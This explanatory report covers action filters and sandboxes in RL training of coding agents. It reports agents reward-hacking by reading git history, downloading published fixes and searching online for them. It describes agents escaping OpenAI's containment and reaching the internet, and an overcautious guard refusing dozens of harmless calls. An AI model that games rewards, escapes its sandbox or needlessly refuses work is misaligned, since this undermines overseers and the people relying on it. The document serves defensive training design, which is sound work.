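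Training also repeats each task many times, which makes systematic errors far more harmful than random ones. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 tasks, with eight rollouts per task and 100 legitimate calls per rollout. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, it makes 3,200 false blocks. If these are spread randomly, most rollouts lose at most a single retry. But the same number could come from 400 tasks in which the filter blocks one needed action in every rollout. The agent would then be unable to complete up to 40% of the tasks.

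Existing studies have found both kinds of error. Parallax's classifier repeatedly misjudged the same types of action, and more rollouts wouldn't fix those errors. Claude Code's gate is less consistent. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it let through 13, 10 and 16 of them. If its decisions on legitimate actions vary as much, a second attempt at a blocked one will often get through.

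Limits on the number of refusals could do more damage in training than in a product, because nobody is there to take over. In unattended runs, auto mode ends the process after three refusals in a row. Under that rule, if an agent keeps retrying a needed action that the gate always blocks, the rollout ends at the third attempt. If the gate instead blocks each attempt at random 37% of the time, the rollout ends this way in about 5% of cases.

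A finished agent starts each new session with the same habits, while an agent in training changes after every update. The agent in training may learn to phrase commands so that they pass, find another way to do the task, or stop using the tool. Any of these would reduce the number of false positives, even if the filter hadn't improved. The agent can also learn from the filter's misses. If the filter misses a forbidden shortcut 17% of the time and the agent tries it once in each of eight rollouts, the shortcut gets through at least once in about 77% of such groups of eight. If the shortcut earns a reward, training then makes the agent more likely to try it again.

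## Ways to protect training while leaving needed actions available

A developer whose filter blocks needed actions can loosen it by writing a narrow rule like the Qwen team's, by allowing actions one at a time as an incremental shield does, or by phasing the shield out. Often, the developer can instead allow the command and limit what it can damage or reveal. A deletion does no lasting harm in a sandbox that the trainer will soon discard, and `git log` can't reveal an answer that isn't in the history. If a refusal is still necessary, the developer can include a permitted next step in the message to the agent.

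### Making the action harmless

A trainer can give each rollout its own sandbox and discard it afterwards, as the cloud-computing company CoreWeave describes in its guide *RL training*. This takes little time. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that starts a fresh sandbox for every rollout. Over 3,699 rollouts, setup took 22 seconds on average, or 2.3% of an average rollout of about 15 minutes, though the slowest 1% of setups took more than four and a half minutes. Preparing the sandbox image in advance helped most, cutting the median setup time from 36 seconds to about one second.

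To make the running example trainable, the developer drops the rule against recursive deletion and lets the consequences of each deletion affect the score. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three delete the stale `build` folder and fix the bug, four leave it in place and fail, and one runs `rm -rf src`, which destroys the source code. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so under GRPO each success has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure has −0.77. The update makes `rm -rf build` more likely and `rm -rf src` less likely. The agent can't learn this difference under a rule that refuses both commands, because both attempts end in the same error message.

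This works only if the tests run in the sandbox where the agent deleted the folder. Many developers, including Amazon, instead test the agent's patch in a second, clean sandbox. *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Alibaba, uses this method so that altered tests, installed packages and running processes can't carry over into the scoring. In the running example, the clean sandbox would still contain the stale `build` folder and would lack the package the agent installed, so a correct repair would fail.

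The developer can solve this by preparing the scoring sandbox with the package installed and the old files removed. The tests are then safe from tampering, but the agent earns no reward for clearing the folder itself. Clearing it only helps the agent see whether its fix works. If a task is meant to teach setup and clean-up, the developer has to score the state of the agent's own sandbox when it finishes, and protect the tests some other way.

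Snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox's state, let a trainer undo one command without discarding the whole rollout. But if the trainer restored `src` automatically after every mistaken deletion, the agent would never experience the consequences, just as it wouldn't behind a shield that always blocks. It is better to leave the failed rollout's reward at zero and start another rollout from a snapshot taken just before the deletion. The trainer can then compare the two to see how much the deletion affected the reward.

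For `pip install`, the developer can provide a local copy of a package registry, the server from which a package manager downloads. The sandbox's settings direct the agent's usual command to this copy. Agents have used package managers to fetch a version of the project that already contains the fix, so the copy should leave out later versions of the project under repair. If the copy holds several versions of other packages, the agent can still practise choosing a compatible one, which it can't do when the developer has installed everything in advance. The agent can't practise installing packages that are missing from the copy.

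One weakness of disposable sandboxes is that the agent may become careless, because deleting files doesn't lower its reward unless the tests detect the loss. An agent that deletes a folder of handwritten notes along with `build` still passes if the tests don't check for the notes. The developer can reduce this risk by comparing the files before and after the rollout and subtracting reward for losses that the task didn't require.

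A sandbox can also fail to contain an agent. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The attacking agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Escape is hardly a concern when an agent runs an ordinary `rm -rf build`, but a sandbox alone isn't enough for an agent that actively looks for a way out.

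### Removing the hazard and keeping the command

A disposable sandbox doesn't prevent reward hacking, so the developer also has to take the published fix out of the agent's reach.

Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the published fix in 1.9%. Their system now collapses the history into a single commit while the agent works. Some tests need the full history, for example to retrieve a file from an earlier commit, so the system restores it for them before grading, when the agent can no longer read it.

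The agent can still use git to check which files it has changed, compare versions of its own work and make commits. `git log` works too, but shows only one entry, so the agent gets no practice at tracing when a bug appeared. In the running example, `git switch` would fail because the maintenance branch is gone.

Du and colleagues trained the same model separately with three agent programs, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6.4, 5.8 and 9.4 percentage points. An agent can therefore improve substantially with the history hidden. The researchers didn't train a version that could see the history, so the experiment doesn't measure how hiding it affected these gains. They also selected training tasks that another model, working in the same kind of sandbox, had solved in one to three of four attempts. If that sandbox hid the history too, this selection probably removed tasks that require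 reading it.

#### Version tags that builds need

Zhao and colleagues remove less from each project. They reset it to the task's starting commit and delete the links to the online copy, the other branches and all later commits, but keep the tags on earlier commits. They did this because, in a trial without restrictions, their agents had listed the full history, opened later commits, reconnected to the online project and searched public sites for the fix.

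A tag is a name attached to a commit, most often a release number such as `v2.3`. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of how projects change their tags, notes that build scripts and lists of required packages often rely on tags. A project might get its version number from the latest tag. Without any tags, the build could fail, or report version 0.0 and conflict with a package that requires at least 2.0. The agent would then fail the task even if its repair was good. Zhao and colleagues keep the earlier tags to avoid breaking such projects. This removes a false positive without exposing the fix.

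They keep a tag only if its commit is an ancestor of the starting commit, meaning part of the history that led up to it. The tag's name would be a less reliable guide, because git allows people to delete a tag and recreate it on a different commit. A tag called `v2.3` may once have marked an old release and now point to a commit that contains the fix.

For their main evaluation set, the researchers remove every tag but keep the packages and other files already built into the sandbox image. The strict rule is then less likely to break a task, since much of the building is already done.

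#### When a lower score is good news

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) provides evidence of how much leaked commit history can inflate a score. It tested eight models on 300 repair tasks in several programming languages, before and after deleting commits made after each task's starting point. In the original sandboxes, agents could use an identifier in the task description to find the commit with the fix. Deleting the later commits raised no model's score and lowered Claude Opus 4.7's by 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.

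Most of that 8-point drop probably came from cheating that no longer worked, though a developer could mistake it for a loss of capability. A programmer who receives a new bug report can't consult commits that don't exist yet, so the deletion removed no legitimate source of information. To find out whether a stricter sandbox reduces an agent's real ability, a developer has to look at how the agent used to solve the tasks it now fails.

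#### Keeping the branch

The maintenance branch in the running example is harder to preserve than a tag. The ancestor test doesn't work because the branch contains commits that aren't ancestors of the starting point, and any of them could include the fix. The developer could cut the branch back to its state when the bug report arrived and search the remaining commits for the text of the published fix. If the search finds nothing, the branch can stay, and `git switch` works normally. This takes more work per task than deleting every branch, so it makes most sense for a smaller set of tasks meant to teach branch handling.

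An agent can still find the answer online after local copies are removed. Zhao and colleagues scan the complete record of each attempt for searches for the project, downloads of it and references to the exact commit with the fix. An attempt with a confirmed lookup scores zero. Because the scan runs after the attempt, it never blocks a command. A mistaken detection would still turn a legitimate success into a failure, so it matters that the team requires lookups to be confirmed.

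### Refusals that point to a permitted step

CoreWeave's guide advises developers to describe what went wrong when a command fails, because how they report failures affects what the agent learns. In LeanGuard, explaining refusals reduced the number of blocked calls. A filter can also name an action it would allow.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built such a shield for agents that follow written procedures, such as a company's rules for booking travel. A language model first translates the manual into temporal logic, and an algorithm turns the result into a game between the agent and its environment, much as Alshiekh and colleagues did. At each point in the game, the algorithm marks two kinds of action:

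- An action is unsafe if no continuation afterwards could comply with the manual.
- An action makes progress if it brings the agent closer to fulfilling an outstanding duty, such as booking the trip that the user asked for.

If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the booking, quotes the rule and supplies the exact call that checks the distance. After a permitted call, it lists the remaining duties and suggests one the agent can fulfil next. It also prevents the agent from ending the task early, up to a set number of calls.

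The researchers compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, which enforces similar rules mainly by blocking, and used the same procedure to write the rules for both. The table shows how often four agents completed a task correctly in a single attempt, averaged over four sets with 191 tasks in total.

| Agent | No shield | AgentSpec, mainly blocking | MENTOR, blocking with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28% | 33% | 55% |
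| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 47% | 56% | 72% |
| Gemma 4, small version | 46% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 62% | 65% | 68% |

On average, blocking raised success by about 5 percentage points, and MENTOR raised it by about 19. The extra 14 points may overstate the value of advice, because MENTOR also tracks unfinished duties and uses a language model to interpret free text from the tools. Anand and colleagues didn't test a version of MENTOR that blocked the same calls without giving advice.

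Their records of individual attempts give more direct evidence. In one task, the user asked for a business-class ticket that the rules didn't permit, so the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, a language-model guard refused 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly treated them as needing the user's confirmation. The agent repeated the same three calls until it ran out of steps.

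The strongest agent, Qwen3.6, benefited least. On two of the four task sets, it did slightly better with AgentSpec, though by less than the margin of error. A capable agent can often work out the permitted step itself.

All these agents had finished training. During training, advice could also restore the learning signal by raising d, the chance that an agent finds a permitted route after a refusal. In the earlier example with a fixed rule, the agent finds such a route one time in five, and 39% of groups give a signal. If advice raised d to four in five, the task would succeed 24% of the time and about 89% of groups would give a signal.

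However, the agent might learn to rely on the advice. It could earn the full reward by proposing any action, waiting for the refusal and copying the suggested call. A developer could prevent this by withholding the advice in a growing share of rollouts and checking that the agent still succeeds in them.

Advice is also useless if the filter blocks every route to the goal, such as every way of reaching the maintenance branch. The quality of the rules limits the quality of the advice. When a weaker model translated one manual, the share of tasks that the Qwen3 agent solved in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%.

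### The case for strict limits

Some harm can't be undone. A trainer can discard a damaged sandbox but can't recall an access token that an agent has posted online or reverse an attack on another company's server. A developer can restore a lost skill with time and money, and can decide later whether that is worth the expense.

Training involves so many rollouts that a developer who accepts a small risk in each one may be accepting a nearly certain accident over the whole run. If each of Amazon's 3.1 million sandboxes had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident within two weeks would be about 95%.

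Filters that judge each action also miss some harmful ones, as Anthropic's gate did, whereas an agent can't get past a closed network by rewording a command. OpenAI adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training, which is a reason to restrict them more tightly than released products.

There is also a theoretical argument against letting an agent explore everything. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) proved that an agent must eventually try everything it can do if it is guaranteed to become optimal, in the long run, in every environment a computer could simulate.

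Suppose an agent permanently stops trying some action. Another environment could match everything the agent has seen so far, except that this action leads to the highest possible reward. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so in the second one it would miss the reward forever and never become optimal. To guarantee that it becomes optimal, it has to keep trying the action. If the real environment always leaves a disastrous action within reach, the agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it has lost the ability to bring about certain events.

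The theorem shows that no exploration method can offer both complete learning and safety when some mistakes are permanent. It doesn't imply that a coding agent needs to take such risks, because it concerns unlimited time and a guarantee that covers every environment, while a developer needs an agent that works well in one broad kind of environment. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor. This agent doesn't have to test dangers for itself, but its guarantee is weaker, since it is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance.

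#### OpenAI's pause and its offline rule

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also cut off internet access for frontier model training, a strict limit that Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, describes as a response to a series of incidents. According to OpenAI's November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier models are still trained without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

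According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement, the job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A false alarm would interrupt the whole job, which is far more disruptive than refusing a command, but OpenAI has evidently decided that an undetected connection would be worse.

The statement has sections on containment during research, internal and external deployment, and incident response, but no heading about a cost to capability. OpenAI's rule excludes live access but in principle allows offline copies of documentation and packages, so the cost depends partly on how good those copies are. Looser limits can also delay training. OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its most capable models to a pause that followed a breach, which stricter isolation might have prevented.

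In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Developers who can't predict what a model will try have a stronger reason to restrict what it can reach.

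#### Teaching the skill later

Strict limits are easier to accept if the developer can restore lost skills after RL. Most of the improvement in Song and colleagues' agent came from supervised fine-tuning, so demonstrations can teach a lot without exploration.

After each phase of RL, Zhao and colleagues test the agent four times on every training task and then fine-tune it on demonstrations from its own earlier successes. Tasks it solves at most once get four examples each, while tasks it solves every time get one. This helps the agent recover skills that slipped during training. But a task with no recorded success gets no examples, so the method can't teach a skill that a filter blocked from the start.

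To teach a filtered action later, the developer needs demonstrations from another source, such as a person or a stronger model working in a sandbox without the filter. If that sandbox is safe enough for collecting demonstrations, it may be safe enough for the agent to practise in as well. The argument for teaching later is therefore stronger for network access, where a trusted person can do things that an untrained agent shouldn't, than for deleting folders. Another limitation is that, in Lv and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained on demonstrations adapted less well to changed tools than one trained through RL.

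### When to block an action

A developer can weigh these arguments with a break-even rule. Block an action if

p · H > V + L

where p is the probability that the action causes harm and H is the size of that harm. V is the action's value now, compared with the best permitted alternative, and L is its value for learning. All the amounts need a common unit, such as the value of one successfully completed task.

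Using the earlier figures, suppose an agent working in a disposable container has a 90% chance of success if it can delete files and a 50% chance if it has to use a workaround. Suppose also that it deletes the wrong folder 20% of the time, which ruins the rollout. Each of these mistakes loses the 50% chance of success the workaround offered, so H is 0.5 and p · H is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The other 80% of the time, deletion raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, so V is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

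To estimate L, suppose the developer expects the finished agent to perform 10,000 tasks. In the earlier example, being able to delete files raised the share of tasks the agent solved by 16 percentage points, which is 1,600 more tasks here. If the agent needs 8,000 practice deletions to learn the skill, each one is worth 0.2 of a task. The benefit is then 0.52 and the expected harm 0.1, so the developer should allow the deletion. With these figures, blocking would be better only if the agent chose the wrong folder about two-thirds of the time.

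Now suppose the same agent works on a live system that holds customer data and has no backup. It has improved and picks the wrong folder only 1% of the time, but a mistake does as much harm as 1,000 completed tasks do good. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while V is about 0.4 and L is close to zero because the agent could have learned the same lesson in a container. The developer should block the deletion or require a person to approve it. Allowing it would make sense only if the agent made fewer than one mistake in 2,500 deletions.

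A backup could reverse that decision. If restoring the data sets the agent back by the value of five completed tasks, the expected harm falls to 0.05, well below the benefit of 0.4.

The rule is less useful when nobody can estimate p or H. No one has good figures for how often a frontier model with internet access would cause serious harm, and a small change in the estimate can change whether the rule allows an action. If a developer treats some harm as unlimited, the rule blocks every action with any chance of causing it, however valuable the action is. Treating harm as unlimited is reasonable for a few extreme outcomes, but doing so for ordinary damage would stop training altogether.

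The rule also compares only two options, and changing the environment may be better than either. For `pip install`, an open network risks an escape, while a ban loses both the task and the practice. A local copy of the registry keeps most of V and L and removes most of p · H, but the copy has to be maintained.
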